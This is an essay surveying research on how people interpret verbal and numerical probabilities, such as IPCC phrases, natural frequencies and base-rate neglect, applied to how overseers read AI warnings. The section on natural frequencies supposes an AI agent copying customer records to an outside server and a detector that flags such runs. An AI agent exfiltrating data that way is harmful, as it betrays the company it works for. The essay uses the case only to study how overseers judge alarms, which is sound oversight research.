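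**The severity of the outcome** can raise or lower the probability people infer from a phrase. In 2011, Harris and Corner found that people took a phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome was worse, in experiments designed to keep severity separate from base rates. Patt and Schrag had suspected in 2003 that severity might lead the public to underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports. Neither effect can explain the whole pattern, because regressive reading lowers estimates for high-probability phrases and raises them for low-probability ones. If severity raises every estimate, it explains why people overestimate "very unlikely", but it should make their reading of "very likely" more accurate.

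**Nested ranges** are a popular explanation for readers' errors, but they can't account for the errors in these experiments. Many readers may assume that the IPCC's "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins. Budescu, Por and Broomell suspected that most people would find the overlap confusing, though they had no data on it. But someone who thinks "likely" means 66–90% will still give a best estimate inside the official range. The overlap also can't explain why so many more control-group answers were correct for Directive 203 than for the IPCC, because neither control group saw any ranges.

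How the IPCC prints its ranges may matter more than whether they overlap. Its 2007 table, like the sentences in several of these experiments, gave only the end of each range nearest to 50%, such as "greater than 90%", and left readers to work out the other end. *Anchoring climate change communications* (2016) describes a test of this format. Wintle and colleagues report that people in the test gave less regressive readings when they saw "66–100%" than when they saw "greater than 66%", although the two mean the same thing.

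The most convincing explanation for what remains is that the IPCC's definitions are more extreme than ordinary usage. In everyday English, people call something "very likely" when it has an 80% chance of happening. A reader who applies that meaning to an IPCC report is following ordinary usage rather than being drawn towards 50%. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2022) points to research in which people are unaware of such misunderstandings, since how well they think they have communicated is unrelated to how well they have.

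### Taking the ranges from the readers

If readers misunderstand the phrases because they rely on ordinary usage, the IPCC could change its definitions to match that usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) worked out what those definitions would be in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. They used the American sample from the multinational survey, in which about 340 people had said what each of the four main phrases meant to them when it appeared on its own.

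Their preferred method represents each person's reading of a phrase as a triangle, which is zero at the lowest and highest values the person thinks the phrase could mean and peaks at their best estimate. Averaging everyone's triangles for a phrase gives a curve showing how well each probability fits it. The boundary between two phrases is where their curves cross, because a different phrase fits better on each side. A simpler method uses only the best estimates and puts the boundary at the value where they are equally common for both phrases.

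| Phrase | IPCC range | Range from the triangle method | Range from best estimates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 75–100% | 65–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 40–75% | 45–65% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 15–40% | 15–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

The researchers then checked these ranges against answers from the British and Australian samples, who had read the phrases in IPCC sentences. The new ranges contained 40–50% of best estimates, depending on the method and country, compared with 25–27% for the IPCC's. The new ranges are only slightly wider, averaging 25 points against about 22, so most of the improvement comes from where they lie.

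The test measures how well a scale predicts what people already think, which favours the new ranges in one respect. It doesn't show what happens when a report adopts a scale and explains it to readers. The British and Australian participants never saw the new ranges, but they had access to the IPCC's table, which should have helped the IPCC's score if they used it at all.

Some of the new definitions are also hard to use. An outcome with a 42% chance would count as "likely" under the triangle method, even though it will probably not happen. "Very unlikely" would stretch to 15%, so the employee with the contract table, whose threshold is 10%, could no longer act on it. A climate panel also has to describe chances below 1%, and everyday language has few words that people reliably take to mean so small a chance. Wintle and colleagues similarly suggest reserving some phrases for the most extreme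 probabilities.

Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with intelligence analysts, using a more detailed method in place of the triangles. They asked 34 Canadian analysts to rate how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100%, fitted each phrase, and drew a curve through each person's ratings. The resulting ranges captured 79% of the readings of 27 British analysts, compared with 53% for the US intelligence scale. But that advantage came from rare phrases such as "remote chance". For the five most common phrases alone, the American scale captured 81% and theirs 79%, according to the supplementary results. The American scale was already close to how analysts use those five phrases, so redefining them didn't help. Redefining phrases helps most when an official scale differs greatly from ordinary usage, as the IPCC's does at both ends.

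Budescu recommends both changing the definitions and printing them, and would also let authors narrow a range when the evidence allows, so one finding might be "likely (60–85%)" and another "likely (65–75%)". A narrower range can settle a decision that the word leaves open. Given "unlikely (3–7%)", for example, the employee would know to file her table.

### Are readers only copying the numbers?

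A participant who sees "very likely (greater than 90%)" and is then asked what "very likely" means can move the slider to 95% without thinking about climate, probability or what the authors meant. If that is all that happens, a higher score shows only that people can read a number off a screen.

Many participants clearly didn't copy the printed range. In the reanalysis by Smithson and colleagues, volunteers who saw the official range beside "very unlikely" gave an average best estimate of 30%, only 5 points lower than volunteers who saw no numbers. Those who saw a narrower range averaged 23%. So readers often rely on their own sense of a phrase even when a range is printed beside it. Those who answered correctly may still have copied the range without understanding the phrase.

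In the 2009 experiment, the typical interval people gave for "very likely" was 23 points wide when the sentence included the official range and 11 points wide when it included a narrower one. Budescu and colleagues took this as a sign that readers respond properly to differences in precision, but readers would produce the same result by copying the range they were shown.

A better test is to remove the numbers and see whether readers remember the definitions. Wintle and colleagues came close to doing this. After the main experiment, they asked 809 people from the same pool what each phrase meant to them, without showing a sentence or a range. People who had just seen the ranges in brackets eight times gave much the same answers as people who had never seen them, with no statistically significant difference for any of the four phrases. The researchers ran the comparison to check that the earlier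 task had not skewed the later answers, but it also suggests that readers did not absorb the definitions. It isn't conclusive, because people were asked about their own usage, and someone can learn how intelligence analysts use "likely" but still use it differently.

None of these experiments had a group that saw only the range, so they can't show whether the word adds anything to it. Budescu and colleagues argue for keeping both because some readers prefer words and others prefer numbers. That is a reasonable argument about preference, but it doesn't show that the word improves understanding.

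Copying the number may be good enough for an overseer who has to make a decision. She doesn't need to learn the vocabulary if the number is in front of her each time. The results are a worry only when the number is left out, for example when a colleague repeats the finding in a meeting, a journalist omits the brackets or an AI system summarises a report and keeps only "very unlikely". Readers then seem to interpret the phrase in its ordinary sense.

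### From understanding to action

These experiments all measured comprehension. Participants did not have to accept, check or stop anything, and they lost no time or money by being wrong. We can still work out when a misreading of this size would matter.

Suppose the contract system writes "an error is very unlikely", using the IPCC's definition, and the true chance of an error is 5%. The employee should file the table without checking it, because a check takes 5 minutes and saves an average of 2.5. If the phrase appears without its range and she reads it as the median volunteer did, she thinks the chance is 33% and checks. With the range printed, the median was 17%, so she would still check. The printed range brings her estimate much closer to the true chance but doesn't change what she does. Her colleague with a threshold of 50% would file the table at any of these three figures, so misreading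 the phrase doesn't affect his decision.

At the high end of the scale, the same tendency leads to too little action. For example, an operator should shut down an expensive process only if the probability of a failure is above 88%. If a system reports a failure as "very likely", he should stop the process, because the official range for that phrase starts at 90%. But if he takes the phrase to mean 86%, he lets the process run. Regressive reading causes needless checks when the threshold is low and missed interventions when it is high. It does no harm when the intended probability and the reader's figure are on the same side of the threshold.

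These calculations assume that people act on the figure they gave with the slider, which is doubtful. In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, Mandel, Tran and colleagues asked people to do arithmetic with probabilities, a task in which copying doesn't help. People answered more accurately with exact figures than with words, but ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80" were no better than words. Comparing a probability with a threshold is easier than those calculations, so ranges might still help with that. But the verbal-numerical format relies on ranges, and its advantage in comprehension may shrink when readers have to use them.

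To test whether adding numbers helps readers make better decisions, researchers would have to give people reports with known error rates, set a penalty for each check and each missed error, and count the correct decisions under each format. They could then remove the printed ranges halfway through to see whether people made worse decisions without them.

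## Does the wording change judgments when the probability is understood?

A reader can attach the right number to a phrase and still be influenced by its wording. Teigen (2025) describes asking people about a lottery with ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. When they completed the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win…", 80% wrote $1,000. They also wrote $1,000 when the sentence began "In this lottery, it is almost impossible to win…". Both phrases fit the same prize, but only the first encourages people to buy a ticket.

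Phrases can differ in directionality, which is whether they draw the reader's attention to an event happening or not happening. "A chance" and "a small probability" are positive because they draw attention to the event happening, even when its probability is small. "Unlikely" and "doubtful" are negative.

Psychologists test a phrase's direction by asking people to complete a sentence with a reason. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) gave people the start of a flood forecast, "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because…", and two possible endings, "it is close to the river" and "it is far from the river". 91% chose the reason against a flood. When the forecast began "There is a small possibility", only 21% did. A phrase can be negative without containing a negation, since 86% also chose the reason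 against a flood after "the likelihood is low".

### Do negative phrases convey a different number?

The reanalysis by Smithson and colleagues suggests that negative wording raises the probability people take a phrase to mean. This is evidence against explaining directionality as a misreading in which people take "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than "a small possibility". Although the official ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" mirror each other, volunteers who saw no definitions put "very likely" at 81% on average, 9 points below its range, and "very unlikely" at 35%, 25 points above its range. They also disagreed more about "very unlikely", even after the researchers allowed for the greater spread expected of answers nearer the middle of the scale.

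Double negatives in some of the sentences could have produced part of the difference, and the two phrases also differ in the size of the chance, so the negative wording may not be responsible. A fairer test keeps the chance low and changes only whether the wording is positive or negative. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, ran such a test with 196 American online workers and 198 British students, who read climate statements containing either the IPCC's negative terms or positive versions such as "a very small probability". For low probabilities, the numbers people gave did not differ significantly between the two vocabularies, so negative wording seems to have little effect on the number itself.

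### Similar numbers, different conclusions

The 2025 study consisted of eight experiments with 4,150 participants, and the researchers registered their plans before collecting the data. In the first two experiments, British residents translated a low-probability phrase into a percentage and did other tasks with such phrases. Participants got a randomly chosen phrase for each task in the first experiment and kept the same phrase throughout the second. One task described a televised discussion in which a climate scientist says a 3°C temperature rise is "unlikely", or that there is "a small possibility" of it, and participants judged whether this scientist agreed with the others. In another, they looked at a graph of projected sea-level rise and chose an amount to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise by…".

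| Phrase | Average probability | Thought the scientist disagreed with the others | Chose a sea-level rise outside the projected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (301 people)** | | | |
| Unlikely | 19% | 53% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 35% | 40% |
| A small probability | 15% | 26% | 21% |
| A small possibility | 15% | 22% | 23% |
| **Second experiment (481 people)** | | | |
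| Unlikely | 24% | 48% | 60% |
| A small possibility | 19% | 22% | 11% |

"Unlikely" conveyed a slightly higher probability than the positive phrases, so a lower perceived probability can't explain why people applied it to more extreme outcomes. Misreading the graph can't explain it either. The second experiment used a simple bar chart of 200 model results, all between 50 and 90 centimetres, and 86% of participants answered three questions about it correctly. Among those who did, 61% still chose an amount outside that range when the phrase was "unlikely", compared with 8% when it was "a small possibility".

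This result also casts some doubt on the percentages people gave. On average, they said "unlikely" meant 24%, yet most applied it to a rise that none of the 200 models had produced. Someone who gives a sensible figure on a slider may therefore still think an "unlikely" event won't happen.

The inference about disagreement makes sense in ordinary conversation. Juanchich and colleagues cite earlier work in which people tended to describe a 30% probability as "unlikely" if someone had just said 50%, but as "a chance" if someone had just said 10%. A speaker who says "unlikely" is often correcting a higher estimate. IPCC authors, however, use the word because their guidance prescribes it, not because they are disputing a higher estimate.

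A televised discussion may also make people expect an argument, so later experiments used newspaper headlines and statements from the IPCC. In the fifth experiment, 802 people each read one of four versions of the same projection and estimated how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with it. They also said whether it drew attention to warming reaching 3°C or not reaching it.

| According to the IPCC… | Scientists expected to agree, out of 100 | Said it drew attention to warming reaching 3°C |
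|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability that warming will reach 3°C | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that warming will reach 3°C | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that warming will not reach 3°C | 40 | 39% |

The numerical version worked like the positive phrase. Readers treat even a low percentage as a statement that something might happen, so replacing "unlikely" with a number also changes the sentence from negative to positive. The experiment didn't test the two together, as in "unlikely (10–33%)", so it can't show whether adding a range would cancel the word's effect. That seems doubtful, because Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested phrases such as "unlikely (20% likelihood)" in 2018 and described the tendency to choose extreme outcomes as robust.

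### Where the effect weakens

The effect on perceived agreement depends heavily on the topic. In the third experiment, "a small possibility" raised perceived agreement by more than one standard deviation for a headline about warming in Australia, but by a fifth of a standard deviation for a headline about falling rainfall in Africa. In the fifth experiment, people's concern about climate change did not differ significantly between the four versions.

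The sixth experiment suggests why. In it, 873 people first said how much warming they expected in Britain by 2100, and the most common answer was 2.7°C. Some then read that warming above 2.3°C was "unlikely" or had "a small probability", and they saw more agreement and better evidence behind the "small probability" wording. The wording made no significant difference to either judgement when the figure was 4.1°C, or when the projections were of winter rainfall.

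A person who expects 2.7°C of warming will think it wrong to call warming above 2.3°C "unlikely", and may doubt that many scientists would say so. "A small probability" conflicts with her expectation just as much but sounds less like a denial. Some of the wording's apparent effect on perceived scientific consensus may therefore come from readers disagreeing with the statement itself.

### From judgments to decisions

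None of these participants had to do anything about the climate. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota's 2020 study also included a game in which 55 people from a university played a landslide expert deciding whether to evacuate an area. Each player saw 48 forecasts, half in the IPCC's vocabulary and half in the positive vocabulary, and learned after each decision whether a landslide had occurred. Players gained 20 points for evacuating when there was a landslide and lost 5 for evacuating when there wasn't. If they didn't evacuate, they lost 50 points when there was a landslide and otherwise scored nothing.

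If *p* is the probability of a landslide, evacuating gives the better average result when

20*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > −50*p*, or *p* > 5/75, about 6.7%.

The computer triggered landslides at the highest probability in each term's official range, which was 1% for "exceptionally unlikely", 10% for "very unlikely", 33% for "unlikely" and 66% for "about as likely as not". Players should therefore have evacuated after every term except "exceptionally unlikely".

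| Outcome | Negative vocabulary | Positive vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed and a landslide occurred | 11% | 6% |
| Evacuated and nothing happened | 17% | 31% |
| All wrong decisions | 28% | 37% |

Players made more wrong decisions with the positive vocabulary but earned more points, because they missed fewer landslides. Over 100 forecasts, they missed five fewer landslides and made 14 more needless evacuations than with the negative vocabulary. The game's penalty for a missed landslide was ten times its penalty for a needless evacuation, so the penalties come to 455 points with the positive vocabulary and 635 with the negative one. On penalties alone, the positive vocabulary is better only if the penalty for a missed landslide is more than 2.8 times the penalty for a needless evacuation.

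The design also favoured caution. "Unlikely" covers 0% to 33%, but in the game landslides followed it 33% of the time. If they had followed it 3% of the time, staying would have been correct and the extra evacuations would have been wasteful. Players saw both vocabularies, which may have drawn their attention to the difference. The evidence that they evacuated more often with positive wording is strong, but the sample was small and the size of the effect varied with the round and the level of risk.

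Afterwards, players rated the negative phrases as more useful for making decisions at the three lowest probability levels. They trusted the positive phrases more, but the researchers measured trust in a way that favoured those phrases. Players imagined that a community had relied on a forecast, stayed put and suffered many casualties, then said how much they blamed the forecaster and would trust the same expert next time. A forecaster who said there was "a small probability" of a landslide had at least mentioned the danger. The researchers did not ask how much players would trust the forecaster after a needless evacuation, the error that positive wording made more common.

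### Words against numbers when the translation is right

Besides directionality, vagueness is a reason why wording might matter after a reader has understood the probability. A reader may correctly take "likely" to mean 75% but can't be sure that the writer meant that. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described people's tendency to avoid bets with unknown odds, now called ambiguity aversion. They would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture of the two.

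Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, tested whether vague words have the same effect. They recruited 200 British residents online and gave each person a lottery ticket in each of five rounds. A winning ticket paid 200 pence and a losing one nothing. The researchers told 149 people the chance of winning in the IPCC's words and the other 51 in exact percentages. Participants then named the lowest price they would accept for the ticket. The computer made a random offer between 0 and 200 pence and bought the ticket if the offer exceeded that price, so participants gained nothing by naming a false price. The researchers paid out one round, picked at random.

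People in the verbal group later said what percentage each phrase meant to them. The researchers first compared everyone. They then repeated the comparison using only the people whose answers were close to the intended number, matched by age and sex with people who had seen percentages.

| Chance of winning | Average value of a ticket | Average price, told in numbers | Average price, told in words | Effect of words when translated accurately |
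|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, "exceptionally unlikely" | 2p | 75p | 76p | −3p |
| 25%, "unlikely" | 50p | 98p | 89p | −10p |
| 50%, "about as likely as not" | 100p | 120p | 109p | −14p |
| 75%, "likely" | 150p | 154p | 140p | −23p |
| 99%, "virtually certain" | 198p | 173p | 163p | −6p |

Among people who translated the phrases accurately, seeing words instead of numbers significantly lowered the price they named for the ticket at 50% and 75%, so correcting people's translations would not have removed the effect at those levels. The differences at 1%, 25% and 99% were not significant. The lower prices were not always worse decisions. Compared with the prices named by people who saw numbers, they were closer to the ticket's average value at 50% but further from it at 75%.

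Directionality can't easily explain these two results, because "likely" is a positive phrase. Directionality should have mattered most at 25%, where "unlikely" points away from winning. The estimated effect there is in the expected direction, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 32 pence lower to 12 pence higher. The significant results are also fragile, because there were five comparisons and only 51 people in the numerical group, and the effect at 50% barely reached statistical significance. Many participants may also have misunderstood the pricing task. They asked for about 75 pence for a ticket worth 2 pence on average, even when told that the chance of winning was 1%.

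### Should low probabilities get positive terms?

Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive terms, such as "a low probability of severe drought", for low-probability outcomes that have scientific support. Severe but improbable events are often the ones worth preparing for, and a phrase that makes them sound impossible discourages preparation. The researchers would keep "unlikely" for claims that readers can safely disregard, such as the claim that current climate change is natural.

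Juanchich and colleagues tested more phrases in their supplementary study, and the results count against the example they chose. In that study, 47% of people paired "a low probability" with a sea-level rise outside the projected range, compared with 40% for "the chance is small" and 19% for "a small chance". A writer can't identify a positive phrase just by checking that it has no negation, and would need to test each one.

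The main objection to positive terms is that they may exaggerate small risks. They didn't raise the probability people gave, but they led players to evacuate more often, including when nothing happened. Repetition may add to the exaggeration. *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, 2022) found that when two sources both use a positive phrase for a low probability, people infer a higher probability than either source conveyed alone. When both use a negative phrase, people infer a lower one. If the two sources rely on the same evidence, the second shouldn't change the reader's estimate.

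Extra caution can be a mistake or not, depending on the reader's action threshold. Positive wording helps readers who would otherwise do too little about a risk above their threshold, and harms those who would otherwise correctly ignore a risk below it. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota accept this, and suggest negative terms where false alarms are the worse error, as in criminal justice. They also consider using both directions at once, so that a forecast would call a 2-metre rise in sea level unlikely and add that it has a small probability. That is clumsy, but it may be the fairest choice when many readers have different thresholds. The effect also depends on which event the sentence describes. "It is unlikely that the flood wall will hold" is negative but should encourage people to leave.

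### What this means for AI warnings

No known study has compared how often overseers check an AI's work when told "an error is unlikely" and when told "there is a small chance of an error", so applying the climate and landslide results to such warnings is an inference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI advised people who were judging from images whether someone was over 21, but it leaves the AI's choice of wording to future work.

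The inference is plausible for the employee with the contract table. After "an error is unlikely", she may think of reasons why the table is right, such as the model's good record. After "there is a small chance of an error", she may remember that the contract has two payment schedules. If she misses an error, she loses 45 minutes more than if she had checked, while a needless check takes 5 minutes, so positive wording would probably save her time if it affected her as it affected the landslide players. But if the true chance of an error is 4%, she should file the table without checking it, and a phrase that prompts a check wastes her time. She would also read the same sentence many times a day and may stop noticing it, although in the game the effect lasted through 48 decisions and was weaker only in the middle rounds.

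The closest AI evidence comes from tests on language models, not people. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on 240 medical, financial, legal and career decisions. Each model saw the same probability stated in two ways, for example as an 80% chance of success and as a 20% chance of not succeeding. The models could recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and their recommendation changed with the wording in 32% of cases. Almost all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and fewer than 1% went directly from "yes" to "no". The experiment varied which outcome a number described, so it doesn't test words such as "unlikely". The result is relevant when one AI system reviews another's warnings before a person sees them. In a smaller test with three of the models, putting the probability into one standard form cut the share of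 changed recommendations from 34% to 7%.

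## When do natural frequencies help people judge an AI alarm?

Percentages are less vague than words, but the percentages that come with an alarm often don't include the chance that the alarm is correct, which is what the overseer needs to know. Suppose a company has AI agents carry out tasks on its computers and uses a detector to flag runs that look harmful, for example because an agent copied customer records to an outside server. According to the detector's documentation, 0.1% of all runs are harmful, and the detector flags 90% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones. To work out how likely a flagged run is to be harmful, the overseer has to combine all three figures.

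Many people would say about 90%. The answer is about 8%, and there are two ways to find it. The first is Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It divides the probability that a run is both harmful and flagged by the probability that a run is flagged at all:

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 0.0009 / 0.01089 ≈ 8.3%.

The second way is to count. Out of 10,000 runs, 10 are harmful, and the detector flags 9 of them. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless runs, or about 100. So it flags about 109 runs in total, and 9 of those, or about 8%, are harmful.

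Someone who answers 90% has overlooked the base rate, which is how common harmful runs are among all runs. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect. Harmless runs outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so the 1% of harmless runs that the detector misclassifies produce most of the alarms. The mistake is easy to make here because the detector classifies 99% of all runs correctly.

The mistake matters when the overseer has to act. Suppose that stopping a run always loses two hours of work, and that repairing the damage from a harmful run takes ten. Her action threshold for stopping a run is then 2/10, or 20%. If she thinks each flagged run is 90% likely to be harmful, she stops all 109 and loses 218 hours. But only nine of them, about 8%, are harmful, so letting them all finish would lead to 90 hours of repairs. She does better still by reading each log before deciding, if half an hour is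 enough to recognise a harmful run. Reading 109 logs takes 54.5 hours and stopping the nine harmful runs loses 18, for a total of 72.5.

### Why the counts are easier

The counts in this example are natural frequencies, so they already reflect the base rate. We split 10,000 runs into harmful and harmless, then split each group into flagged and unflagged. Because harmful runs are rare, only 9 of the flagged runs are harmful, while 100 are harmless. To find the chance that a flagged run is harmful, the overseer can divide 9 by the total of 109 without considering the base rate again. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage wrote that "neglect of base rates is perfectly rational in natural sampling" (quoted in Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*).

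The 90% describes harmful runs and the 1% describes harmless ones, but neither percentage shows how large its group is. Bayes' rule adds that information by multiplying each percentage by its group's share of all runs.

Rewriting a percentage as "90 out of 100" doesn't help. Brase and Hill (2015), in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, point out that putting each group on a standard scale removes the nesting that makes natural frequencies simple. Suppose an overseer reads that the detector flags 90 out of 100 harmful runs and 1 out of 100 harmless ones. If she treats these as natural frequencies, she counts 91 flagged runs, 90 of them harmful, and concludes that a flagged run is about 99% likely to be harmful. That would be right only if half of all runs were harmful.

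Natural frequencies also aren't the best format for every question. If the overseer wants to know how likely a run is to be both harmful and flagged, a table of percentages can show this directly as 0.09%. Fenwick and colleagues describe experiments by Stegmüller and colleagues in which, for three of five displays, people judged such joint events more accurately with probabilities than with counts.

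### How much do counts help?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage published the first large test of natural frequencies in 1995, using problems such as finding the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives a version in which 100 of 10,000 women have cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80 of them and for 950 of the women without cancer, so 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive have cancer, or 7.8%. According to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, participants in the 1995 study solved 22% of problems when the numbers were given as probabilities and 48% when they were given as frequencies.

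Later experiments repeated the comparison with people who might need the skill at work. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* tested medical students on four diagnostic problems, and *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* tested managers on four.

McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, summarise an early version of their meta-analysis, which combined 90 comparisons from 30 papers. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, give the averages from the final version, published in 2017.

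| Evidence | Correct with probabilities or percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995 | 22% | 48% |
| Medical students | 7% | 45% |
| Managers | 20% | 39% |
| Meta-analysis, 2017 | 4% | 24% |

Natural frequencies consistently help people, but some individual studies show a larger benefit than the average across studies. If a designer switches an alarm from percentages to counts but leaves overseers to work out the chance that the alarm is right, most of them will probably get it wrong.

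*On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram from the probabilities, but 87% could after learning to translate them into natural frequencies. The benefit of such training can last. Fenwick and colleagues describe an experiment by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer in which people learned either to use natural frequencies or to put numbers into Bayes' rule. Right after training, accuracy was 75–90% with natural frequencies and about 60% with the formula. Five weeks later, the natural-frequency group had kept most of its skill, while the formula group had fallen to about 20%. But people who learned the formula and were paid for correct answers stayed at about 70%, apparently because some of them practised.

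Pictures help about as much as counts. In the 2017 meta-analysis, adding a picture such as a tree diagram raised accuracy from 4% to 26% for probabilities and from 24% to 47% for natural frequencies. Researchers have long disputed why counts work. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that human minds evolved to handle counts of events, while their critics think any presentation helps if it shows clearly which groups contain which. The picture results fit the critics' view better, though the two explanations overlap, since natural frequencies also make the groups clear.

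### Why most people still fail

Weber and colleagues studied what people do with the counts they are given. They asked 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of them training to teach mathematics, to solve two problems, one about heroin addiction and one about car accidents, and write down their calculations. Each student saw one problem in probabilities and the other in natural frequencies. The researchers then checked which kind of number each student had used in the decisive step.

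The students turned counts into probabilities in 49% of the problems presented as counts, but turned probabilities into counts in only 18% of the problems presented as probabilities. The format they chose to work in mattered far more than the format in which the problem was presented.

| Problem presented as | Student calculated with | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | Natural frequencies | 61% |
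| Probabilities | Natural frequencies | 53% |
| Probabilities | Probabilities | 13% |
| Natural frequencies | Probabilities | 9% |

Weber and colleagues blame habit. German schools teach statistics mainly through probabilities, and people often stick with a method they have learned even when an easier one is available. Mathematical ability does not seem to explain which students used counts. The 42 students training for the most academic type of school solved 50% of the problems, compared with 21% for the others, yet they were no more likely to calculate with counts. The experiment may exaggerate how often people convert counts to probabilities, because its questions asked for a "proportion" rather than "how many out of how many", and its participants had more practice with probabilities than most people.

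Habit also can't explain why 39% of the answers were wrong when students received counts and used them. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* notes that natural frequencies usually require a single addition, which children can manage, and suggests that many people are confused about what to add or don't make the effort. In the alarm example, the text gives the number of harmful runs and how many of them the detector flags, but the question is how many of the flagged runs are harmful. A reader who doesn't notice the difference will answer "9 out of 10".

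Numeracy, the ability to understand and work with numbers, predicts who succeeds in either format. Researchers disagree about whether it also determines who benefits from counts, and Brase and Hill compare two studies with opposite results. Peters and colleagues found that easier number formats helped less numerate people most, since more numerate people can convert the figures in their heads. Chapman and Liu found that natural frequencies helped mainly the more numerate. The tasks may explain the difference. Only Chapman and Liu tested problems like the mammogram one, in which people must calculate something from the numbers, and simpler numbers are little help to someone who can't see which two to add.

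An alarm's designer can spare the overseer the calculation by printing "9 of the last 109 flagged runs were harmful". But the designer could just as well print "8% of flagged runs are harmful", which already accounts for the base rate. Almost all the evidence for natural frequencies comes from people who had to work out the answer, so it doesn't show that "9 of 109" is better than "8%". Kunzelmann and colleagues came close to testing this with advanced medical students, who looked for the right figure in diagrams that already contained it. Fenwick and colleagues report that the students found it in 80% of problems with natural frequencies and in 70–73% with probabilities. That gap is much smaller than in the calculation problems, though the students still picked the wrong number in at least a fifth of the problems in either format.

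### Counts in AI advice

The most direct test with an AI system is by Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*. They asked 50 people without medical training, many of them students, to judge whether 15 photographs showed skin cancer. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 12 of the 15 photographs, and each participant saw one of four displays:

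- The AI's answer alone.
- Its answer with the model's raw confidence, such as "82".
- Its answer with a calibrated confidence, which the researchers had adjusted to match the model's accuracy, such as "72".
- Its answer with the calibrated confidence turned into counts: in 100 samples like this one, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would be benign.

When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about half the time. Only those who saw counts switched more often when the model was more confident, so calibrating the percentage was not enough to make people use it. But calibration changed the scores by only about 8 points on average, so the experiment was a weak test of its effect.

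The counts didn't stop people from accepting wrong advice. When participants had initially disagreed with a wrong answer from the AI, those who saw counts switched to it in 57% of decisions, compared with 44% for those who saw no confidence information. Each group made only about 20 such decisions, so the difference could easily be chance. The model's own confidence also limited how much any display could help. In one of its three mistakes, it classified a cancer as benign with a raw confidence of 94%, so a participant who followed its confidence closely would have accepted the error.

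This display differed from the others in content as well as format. A model that gives the same score to 100 similar photographs would normally call all of them benign, and if the score is a calibrated 72%, it would be correct on 72 of them. Participants were instead told that the model would call 72 benign and be correct on 51. They may have responded to the lower number rather than to the counts. Each group also had only about a dozen people, and participants didn't feel they understood the counts any better than the percentages.

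Before seeing the AI's answer, participants called 59% of the photographs cancer, although only 20% showed it. This could be base-rate neglect, since they had read that one in five Americans develops skin cancer. But that is a lifetime risk, not the share of photographs that show cancer. Participants may also have thought that missing a cancer was much worse than a false alarm, in which case they were right to say "cancer" even when they thought it unlikely.

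Familiarity with a format might matter for AI displays too, as it did for the students in Regensburg. In *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025) treat familiarity as a central consideration in how to show a model's uncertainty, and they combine the display with guidance that focuses on capabilities.

### When the AI has the wrong base rate

A model's advice may not reflect base rates, even when the person using it takes them into account. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 British residents to use ten symptoms to diagnose invented patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants received the base rates in words, so they had no arithmetic to do. They read that the cold was the most prevalent human disease and that dengue was "very rare" in Europe. They then judged 60 patients with advice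 from a model trained on equal numbers of each disease, and 60 with advice from one trained mostly on dengue cases. Half of each model's advice was wrong.

Before they saw any advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, so they had taken some account of dengue's rarity. Advice from the dengue-heavy model doubled the odds that a participant would choose dengue over a cold, compared with advice from the balanced model. As the trials went on, participants using the dengue-heavy model also chose dengue more often before seeing its advice, which suggests that they were absorbing the model's base rate.

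They also made poor use of the dengue-heavy model when it was right. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI's was correct, the participant switched to the AI's answer 12% of the time with this model, compared with 55% with the balanced one. The researchers think people noticed the slant and stopped trusting the tool. A simpler explanation is that participants rejected dengue because they had read that it was "very rare". That was a correct use of the base rate, but the researchers had created as many dengue cases as colds, far more than "very rare" implies, and the experiment counted these participants as wrong whenever the patient had dengue.

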